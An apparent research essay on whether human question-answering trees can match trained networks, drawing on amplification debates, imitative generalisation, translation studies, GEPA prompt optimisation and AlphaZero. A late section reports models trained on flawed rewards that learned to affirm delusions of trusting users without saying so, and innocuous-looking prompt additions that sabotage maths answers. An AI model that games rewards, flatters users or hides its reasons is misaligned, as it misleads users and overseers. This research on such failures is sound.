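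People also make mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues had copies of a language model vote on each move of the Towers of Hanoi, and showed that the winning margin needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each person multiplies correctly 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent, requiring the winning answer to lead by seven votes gives a 99.9% chance of completing 100 billion multiplications without an error. This takes about seven times as much labour, so one token would take roughly a million years of work. Such a large lead may be unnecessary, since networks can usually tolerate small errors.

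Voting works best when each vote covers a single multiplication. A person who computed a whole neuron with 500 inputs at 99% accuracy per step would finish without a mistake less than 1% of the time. More generally, Meyerson and colleagues found that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of steps a worker takes between votes. So the cheapest reliable tree shows each person as little of the problem as possible.

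Working in parallel reduces the time needed but not the total amount of work. With 500 people per row, each computing one neuron, the small network would take under six hours. With 250,000 people, each doing one multiplication before they add the products in pairs, it would take about seven minutes. If the large model has about 100 rows of 32,000 neurons, a billion people could compute a token in about four and a half hours. Adding more people would hardly help, because work on each row can't start until the row below is finished.

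Distillation could reduce the work needed for each answer much further. A model would first learn to predict the values of the lowest neurons, then use its own answers to learn the next row, and so on until it could give the final answer directly. People would only have to do a sample of the sums during training. But the developer would then have a neural network trained to imitate one they already had, and the copy might be imperfect. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* notes that imitative amplification exactly matches HCH only with infinite data, model size and training time.

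### Where do the weights come from?

So far we have assumed that the tree is given the weights. Universality means that the tree can run any program it is given, but it doesn't supply the program. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) shows how large this difference is. It uses a system of 1,857 simple rules that can imitate any computer, nearly all of which take two symbols and produce one. An automated search found a prompt that made a Llama 4 model follow all 1,857 rules correctly, which proves that the model is universal if it can keep extending its text.

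Lewandowski and colleagues then proved the same for small, untrained networks. They left the networks' weights random and trained only a code that translates the rule system's symbols into the networks' inputs and back. Such a network could run a program that translates French, even though its weights contain no information about French. The researchers conclude that training makes a model easier to program, because people can then give it instructions in ordinary language, but doesn't create its ability to compute.

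A clerk with a table of 1,857 rules could do the same job. That is far fewer than the 100 million questions Christiano thought researchers could check for attacks, so a tree could be universal even under his tightest limits on what people may read. The hard part is finding a program worth running, which here means finding the network's weights.

A developer could copy the weights from a trained model. The tree would need no further data, although printing 100 billion weights at 4,000 to a page would fill 50,000 books of 500 pages. The tree passes the reach test, since it gives the model's answers. It fails the cost test unless distillation turns it back into a network, and it fails the understanding test either way. Copying the weights also defeats the purpose of the tree, because somebody must already have trained the model by the method the developer hoped to replace.

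The people in the tree could instead train a network by hand. Suppose the neuron in the first example should have passed on 0.9 instead of 0.4, an error of 0.5. A clerk multiplies the error by each input and by a small step size, say 0.01, and adds the result to the weight for that input. The weights change from 0.5, −1.2 and 0.4 to 0.51, −1.195 and 0.415, and the output rises to 0.47. In a network with several rows, people also have to send the error back down to work out how much each lower neuron contributed to it.

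As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each example. A multiplication and an addition compute the answer, and the other four operations send the error back and work out how the weight should change. At ten seconds for each multiplication with its addition, that makes 30 seconds per weight, so training the million-weight network takes about 4.2 years of labour per example. The chess network learned from about 15 billion engine evaluations, so training it by hand would take at least 17 trillion years, over a thousand times the age of the universe. For a language model, each token counts as an example, and training 100 billion weights on two trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ years.

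Training by hand needs the same data as ordinary training, such as evaluated positions or pairs of translated sentences. With enough data, the tree passes the reach test, but the process takes too much labour to be practical. It does slightly better than copied weights on the understanding test, because people could explain that each weight changed to reduce the error on a particular example. They still couldn't say what the finished weight contributes to a judgment about a new position. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai could not see what a system gains by relearning lost skills through amplification instead of ordinary machine learning. His doubt is hard to answer here, since the people would be doing ordinary machine learning very slowly.

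With unlimited labour, people could also skip training and try every program up to a certain length. They would run each one on a set of examples for a limited time and keep the shortest that got them all right. A program of 1,000 bits is only about two lines of text, but there are about 10³⁰¹ of them, so this option takes by far the most labour. Each yes-or-no example rules out at most half of the remaining programs, so singling out one 1,000-bit program also takes about 1,000 well-chosen examples. Given enough examples, the search passes the reach test for any skill that some program within the length and time limits can perform. People would know why they had picked the program, but unless it was simple enough to read, they wouldn't know how it worked or whether it would fail on cases they hadn't tried.

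Lewandowski and colleagues' search for a prompt succeeded partly because they had a complete list of 1,857 correct results and could guide the search using the rules the model was still getting wrong, whereas nobody has a complete list of correct translations.

People could search more cleverly by thinking about the problem. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* argues that someone with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in two billion years. This figure starts from a guess that someone with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years, and multiplies the time by 100 for each 20-point drop. It assumes that slower thinkers would eventually succeed. Christiano thought that most people above some threshold of intelligence would, but that chimpanzees wouldn't. Even if he is right, a proof is a special case, because people can find and check it by reasoning alone. Someone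 who had never encountered French couldn't work out that *supporter* can mean "to bear" that way.

### Human transistors

Dai raised a more general version of this problem in the comments under the same post, arguing that if people in a tree cannot use or describe what they know about other people, they become "human transistors" carrying out a mechanical calculation. Dai asked why one wouldn't then run the same algorithm on a computer.

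In the extreme case of emulating a network, every worker understands why 0.4 times 3 is 1.2, but nobody understands why the knight should go to f5. If the person at the top asked for a reason, the people below could only give more arithmetic. The tree would also inherit whatever the network had learned. If the network had learned to flatter its users, the tree would flatter them in the same words, even if every worker was honest and wanted to help. Christiano accepted the general point in the discussion with Dai, writing that a long computation he carried out could be unaligned even if he was not. The FAQ lists it as an open problem whether people can safely break down every important task without in effect building an AI out of human transistors.

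Christiano wanted more than the ability to follow each step. He wanted the system's model of the world to be comprehensible in the sense that humans had made it good themselves and so understood how that was done. He also wanted the system to store its knowledge as trees of messages, which an overseer could unpack and inspect. Copied weights meet neither requirement, because a training algorithm chose them and unpacking one gives only a number.

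He gave Dai two reasons for using amplification even when people could write the algorithm down, and he considered speed the more important one. People may know an algorithm that works but takes exponentially long, and amplification might turn it into something that can compete with ordinary machine learning. Searching every line of play in chess is one such algorithm. A model that learned to predict its results could be fast, and people would at least understand the procedure that defined a correct answer.

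Dai replied that this version doesn't need a human overseer, and that another way of approximating the algorithm might work better. Christiano agreed that another method would do just as well if it could compete with deep reinforcement learning, but he knew of none. His reply is a good defence of amplification for skills with a slow algorithm that people understand. It doesn't help with emulation, where the algorithm already runs fast on a computer but people don't understand it. For translation, nobody has written down a slow algorithm that a tree could start from.

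Christiano's other reason was that people can express much more by answering small questions than by writing code. Someone who reads the phrase "can't bear children" can suggest two meanings for it without a rule for finding them. A worker who does this contributes knowledge that no programmer had to write down, which a transistor can't do. Language models can now answer many such questions too, but they learned how from data and can't fully explain how they do it either.

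Dai doubted that this would be enough for harder tasks, such as noticing when the system has misunderstood its user. Saunders had suggested that researchers could train the overseer to notice such misunderstandings, but Dai found it hard to imagine training that didn't amount to teaching people to execute a hand-written algorithm. Christiano did not share Dai's wider pessimism and thought working on the problem directly would settle more than comparing intuitions. The disagreement depends largely on how much each person may read, which again involves choosing between skill and security.

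## Can lessons from experience be written down for the tree to use?

A tree can gain a trained network's skill by copying its weights, but then nobody knows why its answers are right. Written lessons would be easier to question, and workers who have only 15 minutes could still use them. But the lessons would have to be drawn from billions of examples, far more than anyone can read. In 2020 Christiano proposed a method he called "learning the prior", and Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation* (2021) explains a simplified version.

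Barnes imagines people who know dogs but not the names of the breeds, and who have a large set of labelled photos to learn from. In these photos every husky happens to be on snow, but some of the new photos they must label show huskies on grass. A neural network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a photo mean a husky, because that rule fits the labelled photos perfectly. People would find the rule absurd even if they had never heard of huskies. The method makes use of this by searching for the text, *z*, with the highest total for:

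log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

P(*z*), called the prior, is how plausible people find the text before they look at the data. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that someone gives to the correct label *y* for a photo *x* if they assume the text is true. Σ means adding up this term for every labelled photo.

Suppose there are two candidate notes for telling huskies from greyhounds. One describes the dogs: huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like, while greyhounds are tall and very thin. The other says that the dog is a husky if the ground is white and a greyhound if it isn't. With invented numbers, three labelled photos might give these scores:

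| | Note about the dogs | Note about the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of the note | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Husky on snow | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Distant husky on snow | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Greyhound on grass | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Total of the natural logarithms | −2.74 | −7.06 |

The note about the dogs wins, although the other note fits all three photos better. Someone who uses the winning note will also recognise a husky on grass.

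Plausibility counts only once, but every photo adds a term. If the pattern continued, the note about the ground would overtake the note about the dogs after about 50 photos. One labelled photo of a husky on grass would cancel the ground note's gains from about 30 photos. Without such a photo, the search would have to find a description of the dogs that people can apply almost as confidently as they can spot snow. People's good sense therefore protects reliably only when the sensible note predicts about as well as the absurd one.

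Nobody could score every candidate text on millions of photos by hand, so people judge a sample and models learn to predict their judgments. One model predicts how plausible people will find a text, and another predicts how they would label a photo if they believed it. As the search turns up new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, and the models train on the new judgments. When the search ends, people use the winning text to decide what the lessons from snow imply about grass. They label a sample of the new photos, and a final model learns to label the rest.

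Christiano wanted a tree, or a debate between AI systems, to replace the single reader. The text could then be a library, from which assistants pick the few passages that matter for a question. This would also partly answer Dai's objection about translation, since the library would substitute for some of the experience that workers can't use.

### A text as large as a network

A network's weights are already a compressed record of what it learned, so a text that lets people match the network may have to be at least as long. Christiano considered texts of trillions of words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 33,000 working years to read a trillion words. He suggested that a model could produce any part of the text on request, and he preferred to arrange the text as a hierarchy, in which each part unpacks into slightly simpler parts until a person can read them.

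Finding the text is also hard, because the calculation that corrects a network's weights has no counterpart for text. Barnes suggests that people could propose candidate lessons and a model could learn to propose more like them. She would also ask people which of two texts is more plausible, because few could say in numbers how plausible either one is. Even that comparison may be too hard. Someone who knew no physics would probably find quantum mechanics less plausible than many false theories, and a reader who sees only one passage from a library can't tell whether it conflicts with another.

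Some lessons may also be hard to teach in words. Barnes accepts that explaining how to recognise dog breeds is probably much harder than showing examples, and that people who look for named features may not do as well as people who recognise breeds unconsciously. Diagrams would help with dogs, but it is much less clear what would help someone understand how proteins fold.

Her alternative is to make *z* a neural network with written labels, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A blind person could then identify a husky from the neurons for ears, tail and fluffy coat, without working through the photo pixel by pixel. But a snow detector mislabeled "husky" could do equally well on the original photos, and people would have to notice that it doesn't respond to the dog at all. Even when a label is right, they would know what the neuron detects but not how, so this version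 shortens the text but loses some understanding.

Christiano also acknowledged that a person who reads the lessons may do worse than one who has spent years practising on the data. In that case, the method would fail the reach test even if the lessons were written as well as possible.

### What may stay out of reach

A month before he proposed learning the prior, Christiano described the problem it was meant to solve, which he called "inaccessible information". In his sense, information is accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gives the answers they can check would also provide it. People can check a prediction of what Alice will say next by waiting, but what she is thinking may be inaccessible, even if a model uses a detailed picture of her thoughts to predict her words. If asked about those thoughts, the model might describe them, or it might give whatever answer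 its trainers would find most believable, and the trainers couldn't tell which it had done. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) later studied the case where a model has information that someone has tampered with the cameras, while people see only reassuring pictures.

Scientific theories can also rest on little more than successful predictions, but they are usually simple, so Christiano worried less about them than about intuition. Someone who senses that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is steadier than another, may be able to say only that such feelings have usually been right. He thought a company that ignored such intuitions and judged itself only by what it could easily measure would soon ruin its code and its reputation with customers. Similarly, people who ignored their AI systems' inaccessible knowledge might lose to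 competitors. He therefore doubted that amplification or debate would be enough without some further idea.

Learning the prior made him more optimistic, though he said he was nowhere near a convincing argument that it would work. It helps least with lessons of the form "X usually goes with Y". People can write these down and apply them, but if they don't know why X and Y would be connected, they can't judge how plausible the connection is. The first term of the formula then has almost no effect, and the choice depends on the data alone, as in ordinary training.

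### Translating from one grammar book

Barnes called her scheme a research proposal rather than an algorithm. A partial test of its central idea used Kalamang, a Papuan language with almost no presence on the web. A linguist has spent years with its speakers and written a 500-page grammar. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models this book and asked them to translate. The models improved a good deal, so written lessons seemed to have replaced experience.

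The book contains more than lessons, however. It has over a thousand example sentences with translations, and Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated these from the explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, and had it translate 100 sentences. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with the correct one:

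| What the model received | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the language | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Adding the explanations to the examples made no difference to translation into English but raised scores for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points. Aycock and colleagues attribute that gain to the extra Kalamang words in the explanations, because scores rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that the model had seen. A few well-chosen examples did about as well as the whole book or better, with less than 1% of the text. The researchers also trained a small translation model on the example sentences alone, in about an hour. It matched the results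 from the whole book for translation into Kalamang (34.2) but not into English (28.6).

This is discouraging for written lessons, though Christiano's search would choose a different text. The book was written to describe the language to other linguists, and nobody selected its explanations for how well they help a reader translate. The model may also have been bad at applying them. In the same study, a long list of general features of Kalamang and English, such as word order, did help the model tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when it also had the examples.

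Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning over Grammar* that models use grammar better when someone breaks up the work for them. They tested models on Xibe, which has about 30,000 speakers in China, and Chintang, which has about 5,000 in Nepal. In one condition, models received a dictionary and a list of the grammar rules that applied to the sentence. In the other, they received the same rules as a series of steps. Each step joined a word to the words that depend on it, explained the relevant rule and left a blank for the meaning of the phrase. The model filled in the blanks from the smallest phrases up to the whole sentence, much as a question tree would.

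The steps helped nearly every model. For Chintang, they raised one small model's translation score by 23 points out of 100, as judged by a language model that compared its translations with the correct ones. Gains for Xibe were smaller. So breaking the task into steps can make written rules useful for translation. But the steps came from sentences that linguists had already analysed, and they showed how the words were related, which the model had to work out for itself when given the list of rules. When Pei and colleagues trained models to write the steps themselves, the models learned the format but made many errors in the content, and translations improved much less.

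Another 2026 experiment, *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026), instead trained the model that reads the written material. For each sentence to be translated, the researchers gave a model with four billion weights some dictionary entries, five example sentences and, where available, two passages of grammar. They rewarded it when its translation resembled the correct one. Its average score on five languages it had never trained on rose from 18 to 27. Ordinary training on correct translations did better on the languages in the training set but reduced the score on the new ones to 9, apparently because the model stopped using the material it was given.

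Šnajdr and colleagues then repeated the training and the test with one kind of material missing each time. From English into Kalamang, the model scored 34.6 with everything, 33.2 without the grammar, 27.3 without the examples and 26.3 without the dictionary. This is a weak test of what grammar can do, because the model had just two grammar passages, picked for their similar wording. Still, the results fit those of Aycock and colleagues and the research on chess masters, where most of the useful knowledge was also made up of many particular facts. A text can hold those facts, and a worker in a tree can look them up. The skill of combining them is harder to write down, and here the researchers produced it by changing the model's weights.

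### Lessons in words against changes to weights

Grammar books come from human experts, but an AI system can also write lessons from its own successes and failures. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared this with reinforcement learning. Their method, also called GEPA, improves a written instruction without changing the model's weights. It starts with a short instruction and tries it on a few problems. A language model reads the attempts, the scores and any comments, such as error messages, and rewrites the instruction to correct what went wrong. GEPA keeps the new version if it does better, and goes on to improve any version that is the best so far on at least one problem.

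The rival method, GRPO, changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both started from Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights. GRPO had 24,000 attempts at each task:

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Checking claims against several documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
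| Following exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Getting outside help without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

Written lessons did better on five of six tasks, with far fewer attempts. GEPA used most of those attempts to check candidates and learned from only 79 to 737 of them. One reason is that an error message contains much more information than a score.

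The lessons are easy to understand. One instruction, for a system that searches for documents twice, is not to repeat the original question in the second search. If the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the system should search for the region. It is easy to see why this helps, so the instruction passes the understanding test. Other models can also use the lessons, which matters for a tree. Instructions that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model, from 53 to 62.

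But the model could already search for a region without GEPA's instruction to do so. Lessons like this help a capable model choose which of its abilities to use, which may be why they improved results so much on document searches and so little on mathematics. On competition problems, where the model had to get better at mathematics itself, changing its weights improved results more than twice as much as the lessons did.

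Caleb Biddulph and colleagues found a similar limit in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They used GEPA and reinforcement learning in three settings with deliberately flawed scoring, and in two of them none of GEPA's written instructions scored as high as reinforcement learning. They suggest that some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words, though a better search might have found them. Showing GEPA some answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. This is a way to get lessons out of a model's weights after training, even without an explanation from the model.

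The same experiments show why a developer might accept a lower score. In one setting, the scoring rewarded a model for agreeing with users' delusions, but only if those users trusted AI uncritically. Models that learned this through weight updates rarely mentioned it in their reasoning. The instruction GEPA wrote explicitly told the model to look for signs of "blind trust" and then confirm whatever the user suspected, and deleting that part largely stopped the behaviour.

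Readable instructions can still work for reasons that a reader would miss. Biddulph and colleagues found that advice to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model endorse delusions, although the advice doesn't mention delusions. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. A few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, mixed in with the instruction on how to format the answer, cut GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. Most of its answers ended with the words "final answer" instead of the answer itself. Someone who checked those additions line by line would have found nothing false or suspicious.

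### Hundreds of trials or millions

These comparisons favour written lessons when a few hundred trials are available and the reader already has most of the skill. They are weak evidence about skills that take millions of trials, because Agrawal and colleagues stopped GRPO at 24,000 attempts and other projects use hundreds of thousands. GEPA is one of a group of methods in which AI agents keep written workflows, skills or "cheat sheets" from one task to the next. These files can grow for as long as an agent works, but to find out whether they work as well as training, somebody would have to compare the two on the same millions of trials.

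A rough calculation suggests why the number of trials matters. If a learner finds out only whether each attempt was right or wrong, it gets at most one bit of information per trial. English text carries about one bit per letter, so the results of 300 trials could fill no more than about 50 words, while a million could fill a book of 180,000 words. The chess network that plays without searching learned from 15 billion evaluations, enough for 15,000 such books. Its 270 million weights, at 16 bits each, could still hold up to 4,300 of them.

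These are upper limits, and the real lessons may be much shorter. The gaze heuristic, for example, sums up in one sentence what people learn from catching any number of balls. But in chess, the evidence from flipped positions suggests that much of the knowledge is about particular patterns on particular squares. A tree with a good index could consult thousands of books of such patterns. People could check any entry against the games it came from, but they would have no other reason to believe most entries.

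## Can search and explicit evaluation replace positional judgment in chess and Go?

A tree without a book of patterns could play chess or Go by searching through the possible moves, as *Paul's research agenda FAQ* proposes for Go. With unlimited labour, this would pass the reach test. But a practical search has to stop long before the end of the game, and it may then need the positional judgment it was supposed to replace.

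### What a search costs

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a Go player about 250. Looking ten half-moves ahead, or five moves by each side, gives about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ lines in chess (35¹⁰) and about 10²⁴ in Go (250¹⁰). If a person needed ten seconds to judge the position at the end of each line, the chess search alone would take almost four billion working years.

Chess programs avoid most of this work by skipping lines that can't change the answer. Suppose White finds that one move wins a pawn, then looks at a second move and sees that Black's first reply to it wins a knight. White can ignore Black's other replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. If everyone in the tree always looks at the best move first, the number of final positions in chess falls to:

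2 × 35⁵ − 1 ≈ 105 million

One person could judge that many in about 146 working years. The same calculation for Go gives two trillion positions and 2.7 million years.

These savings depend on already knowing the best move, which would make the search unnecessary. Programs partly make up for not knowing it by using rules of thumb and shallower searches, so better judgment reduces the computation a search needs. Skipping lines also makes it harder to work in parallel, since whether a question is worth asking depends on the answers to earlier ones.

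How a search divides its time matters too. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* compares two ways of running the chess program Stockfish 16. The first version spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move separately. The second had 1.5 seconds for the whole position, about the same total, which it could divide among the moves unevenly. Its rating was 224 points higher, enough to score about 78% against the first. A tree that gives every subquestion the same 15 minutes would probably waste effort in a similar way.

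Computers made brute-force search work in chess. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Chess World*, IBM's Deep Blue searched millions of positions per second when it beat world champion Garry Kasparov by a single point in a six-game match in 1997. At ten seconds per position, a person would need 1.4 working years to examine one million positions.

### Judging the last position

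Most games are still undecided after ten half-moves, so a search that stops there needs a way to evaluate the positions it reaches. In chess, the simplest method is to add up the values of the pieces, with a queen worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one. This works surprisingly often, but it can fail badly.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe a line in which White gives up a queen for a knight and a bishop. White has the better position afterward, despite losing three points of material in the exchange, because a few moves earlier White provoked Black into moving a pawn to h6, which exposed Black's king. If that pawn were still on its starting square, the same sacrifice would lose the game. A search that stops just after the sacrifice and counts pieces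 would score both positions the same. People could add a question about the pawn on h6, but they would first have to discover that it mattered.

A deeper search might find the attack that justifies the sacrifice. Depth helps less with a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break into. However deep the search goes, the stronger side keeps its extra pieces, so the material count doesn't change. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a neural network found the only move that drew by building a fortress and correctly evaluated the position as drawn. Words can work better than search here, since a person can often explain a fortress in one sentence, such as "The attacking king has no way in."

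Go has no simple measure as useful as counting pieces is in chess, because every stone is the same and its value depends on the stones around it. Before neural networks, the best Go programs judged a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and counting how many each side won. This replaced judgment with computation, since anyone can score a finished game, but these programs reached only the level of strong amateurs. Search reached the top level in Go only when it was combined with neural networks that had learned to judge positions from experience, as in AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

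### When Stockfish changed its formula

Chess programmers went much further than counting pieces. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in a preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, list the parts of the evaluation in Stockfish 8, an earlier version of the program. They include material, pawns, the mobility of the pieces, king safety, threats, space and passed pawns, which are pawns that no enemy pawn can stop. Stockfish scored most of these twice, once for the middlegame and once for the endgame, and blended the scores according to how many pieces remained. With made-up numbers, a king in the centre might score −0.5 in the middlegame and +0.3 in the endgame. In a position three-quarters of the way to an endgame, it would count for:

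0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.75 × 0.3 = +0.1

A tree could use this formula directly, with one leaf question for each feature, and a chess player could explain why each feature belongs there. But Stockfish's developers tuned the exact weights by having versions of the program play enormous numbers of games against each other and keeping changes that won more often. So even the explicit formula relied on experience to settle things nobody could explain in words, such as why a weakness near the king should lower the score by 0.4 of a pawn rather than 0.3.

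In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions and kept the program's search method. In their tests the new version gained more than 80 rating points, enough to score at least 61% against the old one. By early 2024 they had deleted the hand-written formula. This is close to a natural experiment on whether nameable features can match learned judgment, and learned judgment did better. The network was also slower, so the program examined fewer positions in the same time, which suggests that the difference in judgment was larger than the difference in results. However, the old formula combined with search was already far stronger than any human.

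The network's training complicates the lesson. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, the network in Stockfish 16 learned from the evaluations of an earlier version that used human chess knowledge. Programmers wrote what they knew into a formula, search improved on it, and a network learned to predict the results. This is much like amplification followed by distillation, and it produced better judgments than the original formula. That result is encouraging for the reach and cost tests, at least in a game where search can correct a rough formula. It does little for the understanding test, because nobody can read the network's evaluation part by part as they could the formula.

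### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to judge positions without any human formula. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in the published version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe how the training works, and their preprint adds some of the settings:

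1. The network starts with random weights, and the program plays games against itself.
2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each follows moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, and uses the network's forecast to judge where it ends up.
3. The program usually plays the move that the simulations tried most often, and records how often they tried each move.
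4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to these frequencies and its forecast comes closer to the actual result of the game.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network takes over the self-play.

With *π* for the frequencies from the search, *p* for the network's probabilities, *z* for the result and *v* for the forecast, training tries to make this quantity small, along with a term that keeps the weights from growing too large:

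(*z* − *v*)² − Σ*π* log *p*

If the forecast is 0.2 and the player wins, the first part is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. Training will then raise the forecast for similar positions. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but the search tried it 60% of the time, training will raise that probability too.

The search resembles amplification, and the training resembles distillation. But the FAQ warns against treating this as Christiano's whole plan, because the comparison leaves out essential safety measures, such as inspecting how the system reaches its answers.

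AlphaZero also learns from the results of its games, which an overseer may lack. If its network overrates queen sacrifices, the program will lose games and its forecasts for them will fall, even if nobody can say what was wrong. When an overseer's answers replace results, a mistake that the overseer shares with the assistants could survive every round of training. In chess, the overseer could avoid this by asking assistants to play a position out to the end, since the rules decide who won, but no such rule exists for whether a translation has the right tone.

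AlphaZero's training loop doesn't require any explanations in words. Each "subquestion" is a position, and each answer is a list of move probabilities and a number estimating the game's outcome. A person doing this work might report 0.3 for a position and be unable to explain why. AlphaZero is good evidence that repeated search and learning can build an intuition from the rules alone, but not that people could build one by answering questions they understand.

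### How much search can a network replace?

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* compared the searchless network described earlier with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (an open-source program built on the same ideas) in a tournament. The "alone" column gives the rating when the program simply chose the move whose outcome its network evaluated most highly:

| Program | Network alone | With search |
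|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Searchless network | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | – | 2935 |

These ratings come from games between programs and aren't comparable with the searchless network's rating of 2895 against humans. For AlphaZero and Leela, a search of only 400 simulations added between 440 and 480 points, so either program would score about 93% against its own network playing without search. Even after 44 million games of self-play, AlphaZero's network had not learned everything that a short search could find.

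The searchless network was trained on evaluations that took Stockfish about 24 years of computing time, spread over many machines. It still finished 412 rating points below the version of Stockfish that produced them. The researchers conclude that perfect distillation is not yet possible, and suggest that closing the gap may take a different design or better training rather than just a larger network. For a developer, distillation can greatly reduce the computing needed for a tree's answers but may also make them noticeably worse.

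Search and learned judgment still work best together. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that Stockfish had 3652 points and Leela 3444 on a computer rating list on 19 April 2026. Both programs combine search with a neural network.

### Looking for human concepts inside AlphaZero

If AlphaZero's judgment consisted of familiar ideas, people could perhaps recover the questions it answers. To look for such ideas, McGrath and colleagues calculated the values of many concepts in positions from 100,000 human games. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8's formula, and the researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, they fitted a weighted sum of the numbers inside AlphaZero's network to predict the concept's value, and tested the prediction on 30,000 new positions.

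Many human chess concepts could be predicted from AlphaZero's internal numbers, although it had never seen a human game. In the preprint, those numbers accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish 8's total score. This figure measures how well Stockfish's score can be predicted from AlphaZero's network, not how much of AlphaZero's judgment human concepts explain, since the network can contain information about king safety and much else. The method also finds only correlations, so a concept could be predictable even if the network never used it.

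McGrath and colleagues came closer to the question by working in the opposite direction. They predicted AlphaZero's forecast, *v*, from six of Stockfish's concepts: material, imbalance (which combinations of pieces each side has), king safety, mobility, space and threats. With *c* for the concepts and *w* for their weights, the formula was:

*v* ≈ tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*₆*c*₆ + *b*)

The function tanh maps the total to a value between −1 and 1, and *b* is a constant. Material became important first. King safety, mobility and threats gained much of their weight only after about 32,000 training steps, while imbalance always had little weight. When the researchers used only piece counts, the weights settled near the values that beginners learn, so AlphaZero rediscovered some of the most basic knowledge in chess. The weights show which concepts its evaluation follows, but they don't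 measure how much of the evaluation the six concepts leave out.

The listed concepts seem to leave out a good deal. They usually became no more predictable after about the tenth of the network's 20 main layers, so the later layers were probably doing something the list did not cover. The researchers also split the network's activity into recurring patterns without choosing concepts in advance, and most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained.

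Some mismatches arise because the two programs can stop searching at different points. The researchers examined the positions where their prediction of Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore such exchanges because its search automatically follows them to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle, so its network has to account for what comes next. The questions at the bottom of a tree likewise depend on where the search above them stops, so a list of questions that works well with one kind of search may fail with another.

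An expert could identify some of what AlphaZero learned from its games alone. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the version with 16,000 training steps still misjudged material, and it lost all 100 games to the version with 32,000. He saw king safety as the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps. But he also found the later version somewhat stronger in every respect, which is true but too general to turn into a specific question.

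### Four grandmasters learn from examples

Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not already have. They began with positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. For each position they took the line that AlphaZero's search preferred and some inferior lines. They then looked for a feature that explained the preference, in the form of a direction in the network's internal numbers. With *z*⁺ for the numbers along the preferred line, *z*⁻ for those along an inferior one and *t* for the step in the line, a direction *d* had to satisfy:

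*d* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *d* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Suppose the network had only three internal numbers, and at some step they were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 on the preferred line and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 on the other. A direction that uses only the first number would satisfy the condition, because it gives a higher value on the preferred line (0.9) than on the other (0.4). One layer of the real network has 16,384 numbers, and the researchers looked for directions that used as few of them as possible. For ideas that the preferred line avoids, they required the value to be lower on the preferred line instead.

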